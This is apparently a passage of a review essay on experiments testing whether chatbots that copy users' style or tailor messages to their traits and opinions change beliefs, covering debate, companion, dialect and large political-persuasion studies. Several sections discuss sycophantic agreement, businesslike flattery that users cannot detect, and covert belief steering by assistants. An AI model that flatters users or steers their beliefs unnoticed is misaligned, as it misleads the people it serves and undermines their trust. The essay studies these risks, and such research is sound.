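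### Changed minds

Research on US presidential debates comes closer to measuring opinion. In *Mimicry Is Presidential*, Romero and colleagues (2015) analysed debates between 1976 and 2012 and found that candidates who more closely matched their opponent's linguistic style gained in the polls afterwards. In a follow-up experiment with transcripts of negotiations, observers also thought better of negotiators who matched their counterpart's style. But the voters were observers, whereas an assistant matches the person it might persuade. A candidate who picks up his rival's phrasing may seem to voters to have listened to the question, and that impression doesn't depend on his sounding like them. Polls also record which candidate people prefer, and that can change without their views on any issue changing.

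The forum ChangeMyView records changes of mind more directly. People post an opinion and their reasons for it, others argue against it, and the poster awards a delta to any reply that changed their view. In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) paired replies that had won a delta with losing replies from the same discussion that used similar words, which gave 3,456 pairs in the main analysis. This pairing holds the poster and the opinion constant and keeps the two arguments roughly alike.

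Tan and colleagues found that winning replies shared fewer content words with the original post than losing replies did, but more stopwords, a list of very common words that largely overlaps with function words. Winning replies were also longer, and when the researchers cut the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one, the winners shared fewer stopwords too. The first stopword result is therefore not reliable evidence for style matching. The reversal doesn't prove that matching function words hurts, either, because cutting a reply removes part of its argument, and overlap may vary between the beginning and the end.

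The result for content words held when the replies were equally long. Predictions based on overlap with the post identified the winning reply in about 65% of new pairs, compared with 60% for predictions based on word count and 50% for guessing. The most likely reason is that new nouns and verbs introduce new considerations. Someone who posts that drivers should choose their own speed has probably thought about comfort and recklessness, but may not have thought about how courts would decide who caused a crash. If so, people on the forum changed their minds for the reasons they were given. Tan and colleagues make no causal claims, and their result doesn't show that the same argument would have been less persuasive in the poster's own terms. The posters had also volunteered to have their views challenged, unlike most people who ask an assistant about tax.

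Experiments can keep the argument fixed, but few have done so while matching language. Aune and Kikuchi (1993) studied language intensity, such as the difference between calling a policy "bad" and calling it "disastrous". They grouped people by the intensity of their own language, then gave them messages in strong or mild language. People found the source more credible, and agreed more with the message, when its intensity was similar to their own. This is the most direct support in the older research for the worry about style matching, since the study measured agreement as well as liking. However, matching intensity also changes the substance of the message. "Disastrous" describes a more severe problem than "bad", and stronger language often makes the author seem more certain. People who habitually use strong language may have agreed with the strong message partly because it made the kind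 of claim they would make themselves.

In *Digital Chameleons* (2005), Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee avoided this difficulty by matching movement instead of words. Students in virtual reality headsets listened to a computer-generated character argue that they should have to carry identity cards on campus. For some students, the character copied their head movements four seconds later. For others, it replayed an earlier participant's movements. Everyone heard the same speech, but the students whose movements were copied agreed with it more and rated the character more favourably, though few of them noticed the copying.

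In the identity card study, a machine changed people's opinions through mimicry while the substance stayed the same, which counts as belief steering. It is less clear how far to trust the effect. Joanna Hale and Antonia Hamilton (2016) built virtual characters that copied people's head and body movements after a delay of one or three seconds. In their first study, with 50 people, participants felt more rapport with characters that copied them. In the second, which had 40 people and a plan registered in advance, copying had no effect on rapport or trust. Hale and Hamilton didn't test persuasion, so the identity card finding might still be right. But if mimicry persuades by creating rapport, its unreliable effect on rapport is a reason to doubt that finding. It is also unclear how the finding applies to text, since a written reply has no obvious equivalent of a delayed nod.

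*A Match Made in Language (2026)*, published in January, provides a closer test for written messages. This preregistered study used WhatsApp conversations donated by 191 Dutch teenagers aged 13 to 15. The researchers identified each teenager's writing habits from these conversations and wrote health messages in the style of Instagram posts. Each participant compared 22 pairs of messages. The two messages in a pair differed in one linguistic category, so that one was closer to the participant's own style.

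The results were inconclusive on whether the teenagers preferred the message closer to their own style or found it more personal. There was moderate evidence that similarity made no difference to how effective they thought the message was. They consistently preferred positive messages in simple words, which fits the suspicion that the easiest style to read is often not the reader's own.

These ratings measured how effective a message seemed (perceived persuasion), and nobody measured whether the teenagers' views about health had changed. Changing one category at a time also creates only a faint resemblance. A teenager might well not notice, or care, that a message used pronouns at her own rate. The researchers acknowledge this trade-off and discuss using language models to match style instead. A model can rewrite a whole message in someone's style at once, which would be a stronger test,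 but it would then be harder to tell which changes had made the difference.

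## Experiments with chatbots that copy a user's style

A chatbot can copy a user's style in every reply while it argues for a position. A good test of whether the copying persuades users would imitate each user's own writing, keep the argument the same in every version of the chatbot, and measure users' beliefs before and after the conversation. Researchers have found it hard to do all three at once.

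The University of Chicago thesis *Large-scale Linguistic Mimicry* (2024) reports an early survey experiment in which arguments that GPT-4 had personalised to match people's linguistic patterns were no more effective than general ones. Poor imitation is unlikely to explain this result, because GPT-4 copied people's patterns about as well as people copy each other in conversation.

### Debates with a matched and a mismatched chatbot

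A bachelor's thesis from Leiden University comes closest to testing effects on belief. McMahon (2026), in *Why Are You Arguing With Me?*, had 20 people each debate six statements, such as "21 should be the legal driving age worldwide". Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 and wrote at least 30 words to justify it. They then spent up to five minutes debating a chatbot that took the opposite side, and rated their agreement again.

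In three of the debates, the chatbot was called Agent Star and was instructed to write like the participant by matching their pronouns, mirroring their sentence structure and reusing their main words. In the other three, it was called Agent Sun and avoided the participant's words and style. Both agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

Participants moved an average of 5.7 points towards Star's side and 7.2 points towards Sun's. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .97, against a conventional threshold of .05). The test compares ranks, which were almost perfectly balanced, so the gap between the averages comes from a few people who moved a long way. Sun's effects were also more erratic, with five participants ending up further from its position than they had started, compared with one for Star.

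With 20 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of a few points. It also varied more than style. Mismatched replies tended to sound unnatural, so McMahon let Sun choose between the personas of an analyst who stuck to facts and evidence and a policy adviser who wrote formally about effects on society. Sun may have persuaded people because it offered more evidence or sounded like an expert. At least one participant suspected that Sun was making things up.

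Star had the opposite problem. Because it had to reuse the participant's words, it could run out of things to say, especially when the participant wrote little. One person said it "just repeated the same structure and arguments". A chatbot that copies vocabulary closely may also lose the advantage that new content words seemed to bring on ChangeMyView.

The two agents also differed less in style than McMahon intended. The target language style matching (LSM) scores in the prompts were 0.80 and 0.25, but the agents averaged 0.58 and 0.52. They differed much more in how much of the participants' vocabulary they reused. By one measure, Star repeated about 62% of the words in a participant's message and Sun about 32%. Participants rated Star 2.95 out of 5 and Sun 2.42 on whether the agent communicated as they did, which is not a significant difference.

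Participants found Star's arguments easier to follow (4.00 out of 5, against 3.16 for Sun) and its conversations less mentally demanding. These were the only significant differences among eleven comparisons, and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. In an earlier experiment by Spillner and Wenig, which McMahon cites, people who used a chatbot that aligned its language with theirs similarly reported less frustration and effort.

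It is less clear that participants understood Star better because it wrote like them. Sun's formal prose would be harder for most readers to understand, and 11 of the 17 participants who gave their background did not speak English as a first language. A third agent that wrote in plain English without copying anyone might have done as well as Star.

Easier reading didn't go with more persuasion either. Participants who understood an agent's arguments better tended to trust it more (a correlation of 0.63), but understanding had almost no correlation with change of opinion (0.04). The fluency account suggests that familiar phrasing might make claims feel true, which would predict a higher correlation between understanding and change of opinion. Participants who trusted Star more tended to change their opinions less (a correlation of −0.52). McMahon suggests that they saw it as an honest but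 weak opponent. That would fit the worry that an assistant seems warmer but less authoritative when it gives up an expert's style, though 20 people are too few to settle it.

### Adaptation that users did not recognise

Style matching may work poorly in a debate, since an opponent who repeats your own words back to you can sound condescending. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) tested it in a friendlier setting, asking 162 American adults to chat for ten minutes about everyday topics with a companion chatbot called Kagami. For half of them, the chatbot kept to a style that its instructions described as "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". For the other half, before each reply, software analysed the function words in the user's last five messages and turned the result into an instruction for the chatbot, such as to adopt a casual and social tone.

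The researchers had registered their plan in advance and predicted that the adaptive style would do better. Instead, users found it less satisfying (p = .009) and less personal (p = .046) than the fixed style. They also trusted it slightly less, although that difference just missed statistical significance (p = .056). They even rated the adaptive chatbot lower for adapting to the way they talked, at 3.74 out of 5 compared with 4.14 for the chatbot with the fixed style (d = 0.48). The effect size d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

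Brandt and Wang think users could not form a clear idea of the adaptive chatbot's character because its tone kept changing. This would be an expectancy violation, since people expect a conversation partner to stay recognisably the same between messages. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and did not vary how steady the chatbot's style was.

A simpler possibility is that the adaptation hardly worked. On average, the two chatbots matched their users equally well by LSM score. The adaptive chatbot was objectively more adaptive only in that its matching held up better over the conversation, while the fixed-style chatbot's matching declined. An instruction to be "casual" is also a crude summary of someone's use of articles and pronouns. GPT-4.1-nano, the very small model behind the chatbot, may have followed it by being generically chatty.

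The experiment is therefore better evidence about one method of matching than about matching in general. It also had seven main outcomes, and the differences in satisfaction, personalisation and trust would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. The result for perceived adaptation is stronger (p = .003). It suggests that people call a chatbot adaptive when it responds well to what they say, and pay little attention to its function words. Brandt and Wang did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed.

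### Replies in a minority dialect

Users are much more likely to notice when a chatbot adopts a dialect. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues, 2025) studied two groups of Americans. The first was 498 speakers of African American English, a variety spoken mainly by Black Americans, with its own grammar and pronunciation. The second was 487 people who use Queer slang, words and phrases associated with LGBTQ communities and strongly influenced by African American English.

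Participants watched two short videos designed to test attention, then answered difficult questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. For one video a chatbot offered help in standard American English, and for the other it used the participant's dialect or slang. Each offer opened in a friendly way and expressed moderate confidence, but didn't include the answer. The researchers counted how often participants chose to use the chatbot's response instead of working out the answer themselves.

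Hiding the answers avoided a problem in the Leiden debates, because neither version of the chatbot could have better arguments. But GPT-4 translated the standard phrases into each dialect, and its wording might have changed how confident an offer sounded. Basoah and colleagues kept only the translations that at least four out of five human checkers identified as the intended dialect or slang.

Speakers of African American English relied slightly more on the chatbot that used standard English (d = 0.12). They also trusted it more (d = 0.19), found it more satisfying and less frustrating, and clearly preferred it overall. Among users of Queer slang, the difference in reliance was smaller and not significant (d = 0.08, p = .09), and they did not trust or prefer either chatbot more than the other. They found the standard English chatbot less frustrating, but the one that used slang gave them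 a stronger sense that someone was there (d = 0.23).

Comments from the two groups help explain the difference. The researchers tagged 32% of the comments from Queer slang users as expressing positive emotions about the slang chatbot, compared with about 4% for African American English. One Queer slang user wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!" Others thought the chatbot was mocking them, or complained that even people who use the slang "don't talk like that constantly". Strong reactions in both directions could average out to near zero, so the lack of an overall preference does not mean the slang made no difference to individuals.

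Speakers of African American English more often found the imitation unnatural. One said it sounded "like a joke". Another objected to an AI using such language, particularly if the programmer wasn't Black. Some instead repeated a common prejudice against the dialect, saying that the chatbot seemed not to know "proper English", while the standard version sounded intelligent. Better imitation might satisfy people who find the chatbot's dialect clumsy, but it would not satisfy those who think a machine has no right to use it, and might make matters worse. Basoah and colleagues suggest that speakers feel more ownership of African American English because they often learn it at home as children, whereas most people pick up Queer slang later.

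Participants had not written to the chatbot in either dialect. The questions were in standard English, and participants answered by choosing a button. The chatbot was therefore matching a dialect associated with their group, not their own writing, much as nurses who use elderspeak adjust to a stereotype of old people. A user who has just written a few messages in African American English might respond differently to a reply in the same dialect.

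The figures also exclude everyone who did not recognise the chatbot's dialect, so they cover 399 of the 498 speakers of African American English and 406 of the 487 users of Queer slang. This exclusion suits a study of how people react to imitation, but the results provide little evidence about matching that people don't notice, which is the main worry about belief steering. Accepting help with a hard question is also different from changing a belief, though it does show whose advice a person is willing to trust.

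### Matching manner and matching opinion

Agreement rarely irritates people the way imitation often does. *Bytes of a Feather* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) compared similarity in personality with similarity in opinion in an experiment with 1,000 people in Britain. Participants filled in questionnaires about how extroverted they were and what they thought about one of five issues, such as whether the rich should pay more tax. Each then spent three to five minutes discussing the issue with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to be extroverted or introverted and to argue for or against the proposal.

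Extroversion is a personality trait, but here it showed mainly in language. The introverted chatbot, for example, used fewer positive and social words and spoke more concretely. Introverts trusted it less than extroverts did and thought it less competent, though they should have liked it best if similar people attract. The extroverted chatbot did equally well with both groups. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts found it tiring to keep a conversation going with such a hesitant partner, or that everyone has got used to outgoing assistants.

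Introverts also felt less similar to the introverted chatbot than extroverts did. The people whom the similarity was supposed to attract therefore did not perceive it, just as the speed daters whose function words matched did not feel they had more in common.

Matching participants' opinions had a much clearer effect than matching their personality. Participants who agreed with the chatbot trusted it more and found it warmer, more competent and more similar to themselves. In a joint analysis of both kinds of matching, the standardised effect on trust was 0.22 for opinion and −0.07 for personality. An assistant trained only to get good ratings would therefore do better to agree with its users than to sound like them.

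A chatbot's manner can still affect how people react when it agrees with them. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot gave a balanced overview and asked for the user's opinion. One version then argued only for the user's side, while another kept presenting both sides. Each version had a complimentary form that praised the user's points and a neutral form that used professional language without praise.

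When the chatbot was complimentary, participants found it less authentic if it shifted to their opinion (3.55 out of 7) than if it stayed balanced (4.03). When it was neutral in tone, they found it more authentic if it shifted to their opinion (4.09) than if it stayed balanced (3.71). Statistical modelling linked higher authenticity to greater trust. Praise and agreement together apparently made it obvious that the chatbot was trying to please, and several participants complained of a "yes man". Without the praise, some took the agreement as a sign that they had reasoned well. One man who had talked to the neutral, agreeing chatbot did not think it was programmed to agree: "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars."

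A businesslike tone may therefore make sycophancy harder to spot. However, the interaction effect was only modestly significant (p = .033) and concerned a single topic. Participants also rated the complimentary chatbot as barely more complimentary than the neutral one (4.97 versus 4.81 out of 7). Since the neutral version was also more formal, it isn't clear whether the lack of praise or the formality made its agreement seem sincere. The researchers did not match either chatbot's manner to the user's.

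Their evidence on belief is weaker still. Attitudes to self-driving cars did not change significantly on average, but the average could also stay the same if a chatbot made enthusiasts keener and sceptics more sceptical. Sun and Wang therefore also counted how many people kept or strengthened their initial view. The share was highest for the neutral chatbot that agreed, at 72.9%, and lowest for the neutral chatbot that stayed balanced, at 57.1%. But this measure counts people whose views did not change as reinforced, and the average change was slightly larger with the balanced chatbots. The researchers treat the pattern as exploratory.

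### Feeling persuaded and changing one's mind

Eder and colleagues measured perceived persuasion and actual persuasion, meaning how far people's opinions moved towards the chatbot's position. People rated the chatbot as more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but their opinions moved further when it disagreed with them.

This is less contradictory than it sounds, because the questions about perceived persuasion asked whether the chatbot was persuasive and convincing and whether it argued compellingly. People tend to think well of arguments for what they already believe, so someone who already wants higher taxes on the rich can sincerely call an argument for such taxes compelling without having changed her mind.

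McMahon asked participants more directly whether they felt that the system had persuaded them. They gave the matched agent 2.84 out of 5 and the mismatched one 2.53, although the mismatched one had changed their beliefs slightly more. Neither difference was significant, so this adds only weak evidence that matching affects how persuaded people feel more than how much their beliefs change. If so, studies that only ask how effective a message seems, such as the one with Dutch teenagers, may overstate how much matching changes beliefs.

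Part of the result on actual persuasion may reflect how much room participants had to change their answers. Someone who already gives the strongest possible answer in favour of a proposal can't move any further towards a chatbot that supports it. Eder and colleagues found that only about 3% of participants had reached the end of the scale, so these cases explain little of the result. But a participant at 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 can move at most half a point towards a chatbot that agrees with her, compared with three and a half points towards one that doesn't.

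Measurement error could produce the same pattern without any persuasion. Suppose someone's settled opinion is 4, but she answers 4.5 the first time and 4 the second. She will seem to have moved half a point towards a chatbot that opposed the proposal, or half a point away from one that supported it. Because of such errors, people who give extreme first answers tend to give more moderate second ones, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Disagreement will therefore look more persuasive than agreement.

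On average, participants moved about 0.2 points towards the chatbot's position, both when it argued for the proposal and when it argued against it. Regression to the mean can't fully explain this, because it would raise some scores and lower others whichever side the chatbot took. The conversations therefore did persuade people, but it is uncertain how much more persuasive the chatbots were when they disagreed with participants than when they agreed. A control group that answered the questions twice without talking to a chatbot would have shown how much scores change on their own, so that this change could be subtracted.

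A chatbot that disagrees probably does have an advantage, since people have usually heard the arguments for their own side. But the comparison probably also understates the effect of a chatbot that agrees, because an agreement scale may barely register when someone becomes more certain of what they already thought. Asking people how confident they are, or whether they would still consider the other side, might reveal effects that the scale doesn't.

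The chatbot's personality, by contrast, made almost no difference to how much people's opinions changed. The extroverted and introverted versions shifted opinions by 0.198 and 0.200 points, and neither was more persuasive to people with a matching personality. This null result deserves more weight than the one from Leiden because it comes from 1,000 people, though matching extroversion is only a rough proxy for matching style.

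Trust is also an unreliable guide to influence. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked 360 people in Britain and the European Union to talk for three minutes with a chatbot collecting donations for a fictional wildlife charity. The chatbot had eight versions, each combining an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive manner, and emotional or rational reasoning. Each participant then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give.

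Donations did not differ significantly across the eight personalities (p = .07). People trusted the pessimistic chatbots less and thought them less competent, yet gave them very slightly more, a difference of borderline significance. Across all participants, however, each extra point of trust in the chatbot was associated with about €0.97 more in donations. The most likely explanation is that generous people, or people who cared about wildlife, were also more willing to trust a chatbot that raised money for it. In that case, making a chatbot seem more trustworthy would not necessarily raise more money.

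None of the eight personalities depended on the user's own, so the study doesn't test matching. The personalities also changed what the chatbots said. Pessimistic chatbots had instructions to dwell on loss and death and never mention hope, which may move people to give for reasons unrelated to tone. In a separate check, people correctly identified whether a chatbot was authoritative or submissive only 59% of the time.

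### Understanding, trust and belief

The experiments also differ in what they matched and in what they let vary along with it.

| Experiment | What the chatbot matched | Did the substance stay the same? | Measure closest to belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| McMahon | The user's writing, mainly vocabulary | No, the mismatched agent used expert personas | Change in agreement |
| Brandt and Wang | The user's writing, through general instructions about tone | Not checked | None |
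| Basoah and colleagues | A dialect or slang of the user's group | Nearly, since no answers appeared | Accepting the chatbot's help |
| Eder and colleagues | Personality and opinion | No, the conversation was open | Change in agreement |
| Sun and Wang | Opinion | No, one version gave only one side | Change in attitude |
| Genç and colleagues | Nothing about the user | No, some versions spoke of hope and others of loss | Virtual donation |

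The evidence that matching helps people understand comes from the Leiden debates and earlier work on effort, but plain language might explain the benefit. The evidence on trust mostly goes against matching. No experiment described here found that copying a user's style significantly raised trust, and a dialect match lowered it among speakers of African American English. Agreement did raise trust, but it concerns the substance of an answer rather than its style.

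No experiment has yet shown that a chatbot changes users' beliefs by matching their style, but the experiments don't rule it out. A study of 20 people could miss a small effect that would still matter if an assistant talks to hundreds of millions. The chatbots that copied users' writing also ran on small models, which repeated themselves or reduced a person's style to "casual". More capable models might match a user's style closely while keeping the argument intact, and users might then not notice or object.

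The settings were also unusual. People who want an assistant's help with a rash or a pension may scrutinise its style less than people whom researchers have told to debate with it. McMahon deliberately avoided polarising topics, and Eder and colleagues chose issues on which opinions were not too entrenched. Those choices should have made opinions easier to change, so they can't explain why matching failed to change them. But they leave open whether matching matters more on questions that touch on users' identity, where a chatbot that sounds like one of their own group might sway them more.

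Any effect of a matched style could weaken or grow over time. Each conversation lasted ten minutes at most, and the researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards. In Hovland and Weiss's experiment, the advantage of a trusted source had disappeared after four weeks, and any small effect of a matched style might fade just as quickly. But someone who uses the same assistant every day for a year might get used to its imitation and stop checking its answers.

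## Experiments with messages fitted to a user's traits, values or group

Tailoring means fitting a message to what the sender knows or guesses about the recipient, such as her personality, values or group. A chatbot can copy a user's style from her words alone, but to tailor a message it has to decide what sort of person she is and what would appeal to someone like that. Tailoring often changes the argument, and it can do so without changing the register. In research on volunteering, messages about networking worked better on people who wanted to make contacts, and those about helping society worked better on altruists.

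Tailoring experiments are indirect evidence about style, because a tailored message may persuade through its arguments. But some of them are far larger than any experiment on copying style, and they help set an upper limit on its effect, because if fitting both the argument and the tone to a person adds little, fitting the tone alone probably adds less.

### Two meta-analyses that seem to disagree

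Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022), in *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior*, pooled the results of 702 experiments with more than 200,000 participants and found that messages matched to people's motives were more persuasive than comparison messages, with an average effect of r = .20. Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026), in *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, reviewed 41 studies and concluded that targeting people by their personality has an overall effect close to zero.

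The correlation r runs from −1 to 1. At r = .20, someone who read the matched message would be more persuaded than someone who read the comparison message about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That effect is small to moderate, but large for this field, where matching messages to people's age, sex or beliefs about health has usually produced an r below .10.

In many of the 702 experiments, researchers did not have to guess what the recipient was like. Some asked people about their goals and values. Others created a motive, for example with a task that made participants think about their ties to other people, and then matched the message to it. Still others matched the message to a product, promoting chocolate for its taste and granola bars for their nutrition. The average effect was .22 when researchers manipulated the motive, .17 when they measured it and .14 when they inferred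 it from a characteristic such as nationality, though the gap between the last two could be due to chance.

The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. Matched messages beat messages that clashed with people's motives by .30, but beat generic messages by only .17. Much of the advantage over clashing messages may come from not annoying people, and a generic message can avoid annoying them without using any information about them. Results varied so widely that Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues expect some matched messages to do worse than the alternative.

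In psychological targeting, the practice that Perla and colleagues reviewed, a computer model first predicts people's personality from their digital traces, and the advertiser then sends each person a message written for that personality. The practice became famous partly through *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), which reported up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases when adverts matched people's extroversion or openness to experience. A 50% rise may mean few extra sales if few people were buying before.

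Perla and colleagues found that digital traces predict only about 5% of the variance in personality, so a trait guessed from those traces has a correlation of about .22 (the square root of .05) with the person's true trait. Suppose that a message matched to someone's true personality had the .17 advantage found for measured motives, and that the guess matters only through the trait it is meant to capture. A message matched to the guess would then have an advantage of about .22 × .17, or .04. About 52% of the time, its recipient would be more persuaded than someone who read the comparison message.

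Even the .17 is probably too high, because it comes mostly from what people said they thought or intended, and Perla and colleagues found that messages tailored to personality had negligible effects on behaviour. They also found that studies with weaker methods tended to report more accurate predictions. The two meta-analyses are compatible, since an appeal can work on people whose motives are known and still fail when a computer has to guess them.

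An AI assistant may have to guess less about people than an advertiser does, because users tell it about their debts, their children and their religion, sometimes over many months. If it draws the right conclusions from what they say, its tailoring could be closer to that in the experiments that measured people's motives than in those that inferred personality from traces of their behavior.

### The same policy in two moral vocabularies

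Moral reframing is a kind of motivational matching that the social scientists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer developed for politics. It supports a policy with values that the other side is thought to hold. It draws on research in which American liberals put more weight than conservatives on care and fairness, while conservatives put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity. A campaigner who wants to close coal plants might say to a liberal:

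> Coal smoke gives children asthma, and the families who live nearest the plants suffer most. We should close the plants to protect them.

And to a conservative:

> Coal smoke fouls the air and dirties the land our grandparents left us. We should close the plants to keep the country clean.

Both versions make the same recommendation, but the first depends on a claim about illness and the second on a claim about the land, and a reader could accept either claim and reject the other. Moral reframing therefore changes the substance of a message as well as its vocabulary. Feinberg, Willer and a colleague wrote a longer appeal of the second kind, urging readers to save America's natural wonders from pollution, for *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026).

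A megastudy tests many messages at once on one large sample. Voelkel, Ashokkumar, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental groups. According to ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most cited climate messages*, the appeal to keep American land pure was among the more effective.

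The messages worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans, which makes moral reframing an unlikely explanation for their success. If an appeal to purity persuaded conservatives because it matched their values, it should have persuaded liberals much less. More likely, it is a decent argument that environmental campaigners had neglected, in which case they could send it to everyone.

The assumption about who holds which values may also be wrong. In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) asked people for their most important moral value instead of inferring it from their politics. Across three experiments with 3,455 participants, most liberals and most conservatives named care and compassion. Climate messages built on a person's own top value did modestly better on measures such as concern and policy support. Messages built on the wrong value backfired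 among moderates and conservatives.

This is the same error as elderspeak. An assistant that took the phrase "death tax" as a sign that a user valued tradition, and so appealed to tradition, could make her less receptive than if it had given her the same answer as everyone else.

### Adverts written for a personality

Until recently, a person had to write every version of a tailored message. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) showed in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that a language model could write them from a one-line instruction. In their first study, GPT-3 wrote an iPhone advert for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet", along with similar pairs for three other traits. The 120 participants said which advert in each pair was more effective, then filled in a personality questionnaire.

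People who scored higher on extroversion, openness or conscientiousness leaned towards the advert written for that trait. Agreeableness made no significant difference. The pattern held in a repeat with 471 people, although the effects were smaller. Telling some of them that an AI had written the adverts to suit particular personalities did not detectably weaken the effects. These participants apparently didn't mind the tailoring, perhaps because people expect adverts to try to sell something, although accommodation theory suggests that people mind an adjustment more when they suspect its motive.

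Across seven experiments with 1,788 participants, Matz and colleagues concluded that personalised messages had more influence, but the results were uneven. For trainers, only openness and extroversion predicted which advert people preferred, and messages about exercise showed no significant matching effect. The iPhone studies compared matched adverts with adverts aimed at the opposite personality, which makes matching look more effective than a comparison with a generic advert would. Participants also judged which advert seemed more effective, which is a measure of perceived persuasion.

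The adverts in such experiments differ in content as well as style. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, tried to separate the two in three studies with 618 people in China. In the first, GPT-4 wrote about smartwatches and flu vaccines with no restrictions on content. Its smartwatch text for readers low in openness offered "one-tap access to health data, calls, and payments", while the text for readers high in openness described the watch as "a timepiece of art" and included little about its functions. Matching worked for only one of the four combinations of product and trait.

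In the second study, the researchers told GPT-4 to cover the same features in every version, such as health monitoring, calls and mobile payment. The reader high in openness now read that she could pay "with a light touch at a café corner", while the other reader read that the watch "handles everyday shopping with ease". Matching effects appeared in nearly every comparison, with d between 0.32 and 0.45. The third study used five new topics and found matching effects in 16 of 18 comparisons, with d between 0.27 and 0.68.

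This result is the best evidence in the tailoring research that style matters, because the information stayed nearly the same. Eder and colleagues, by contrast, found that an extroverted or introverted chatbot did no better with people of its own type. One reason for the difference may be how the effect was measured. Xu, Zhou and Zhao showed each participant both versions side by side and asked which was more persuasive, which made them feel more positive and which made them likelier to act. Their effect size, d, is the gap between the preferences of people high and low in a trait, so it doesn't measure how far anyone's opinion moved.

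The content meant to be fixed also varied slightly. The vaccine message gave conscientious readers one reason to get vaccinated, protecting other people's health, and careless readers another, avoiding "unnecessary trouble". The comparison between free and fixed content also used separate groups of participants, so differences between the groups may explain some of the improvement.

Participants as a whole preferred the outgoing version of an advert for a music festival (d = 0.65 to 0.74) and the warm version of an appeal for disaster victims (d = 0.49 to 0.52). These preferences were at least as large as the matching effects. Xu, Zhou and Zhao attribute them to shared expectations about how people talk about a subject, which a copywriter could exploit without any information about the reader.

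### Large trials of political persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured changes of opinion directly, with a much larger sample than the other experiments. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a set position over two to ten turns, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The average condition moved opinions by 9.4 points.

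The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to give the model the participant's initial rating and written explanation of it. The second was to train models on past conversations, along with each person's rating and explanation and nine other facts about them, such as age, gender and party. The third was to use a reward model, a second AI system that predicts how far a reply will shift someone's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would shift that person's opinion most.

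Together, these methods added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No single method added more than one point in any of the studies. Other changes to the models mattered more:

| Change to the chatbot | Added effect on opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 |
| Instructing it to use facts and evidence, compared with just being persuasive | 2.29 |
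| Choosing replies with a reward model, for openly available models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, for commercial models | 0.63 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.59 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be about the same size, so the 3.50-point difference between them probably comes from how OpenAI trained the model after pretraining. A developer could therefore make an assistant considerably more persuasive in an ordinary update, without giving it any information about its users.

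The personalisation figure measures what the models gained from extra information about a user, which is only part of the benefit of adapting to her. Every chatbot in the experiment, with or without her profile, could read her messages, respond to her objections and pick up her style. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message from the same model. Some of that advantage may come from answering what the user said, and none of it is included in the table's personalisation figure.

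Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* by comparing single messages as well as conversations. They ran two experiments, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on whether parents should control how schools teach controversial topics. GPT-4 argued against each participant's view with a generic message, a message tailored to their background and beliefs, a direct debate or a motivational interview, in which it asked participants to find their own reasons to change.

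Opinions typically moved by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the tailored message did no better than the generic one. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about two points but not one as small as the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found, so the two results are consistent.

Argyle and colleagues also checked what the tailoring had changed. They converted each text into numbers representing its meaning and plotted similar texts close together. The full texts of the generic and tailored messages formed separate clusters, but one-sentence summaries of their arguments overlapped. GPT-4 had mostly changed the presentation and kept the core argument, so the lack of a benefit from tailoring is more relevant to style than most results on tailored messages. However, a one-sentence summary is a coarse test, because two messages with the same core argument can cite different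 evidence or express different degrees of certainty.

### Why facts did more than personal appeals

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that the chatbots persuaded people mainly through information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. They compared eight instructions for how the models should argue. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence produced the most claims and the largest changes of opinion. Telling them to use moral reframing did significantly worse than telling them to be as persuasive as they could.

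Across the instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of opinion change. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among models trained by commercial developers. When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o averaged more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions.

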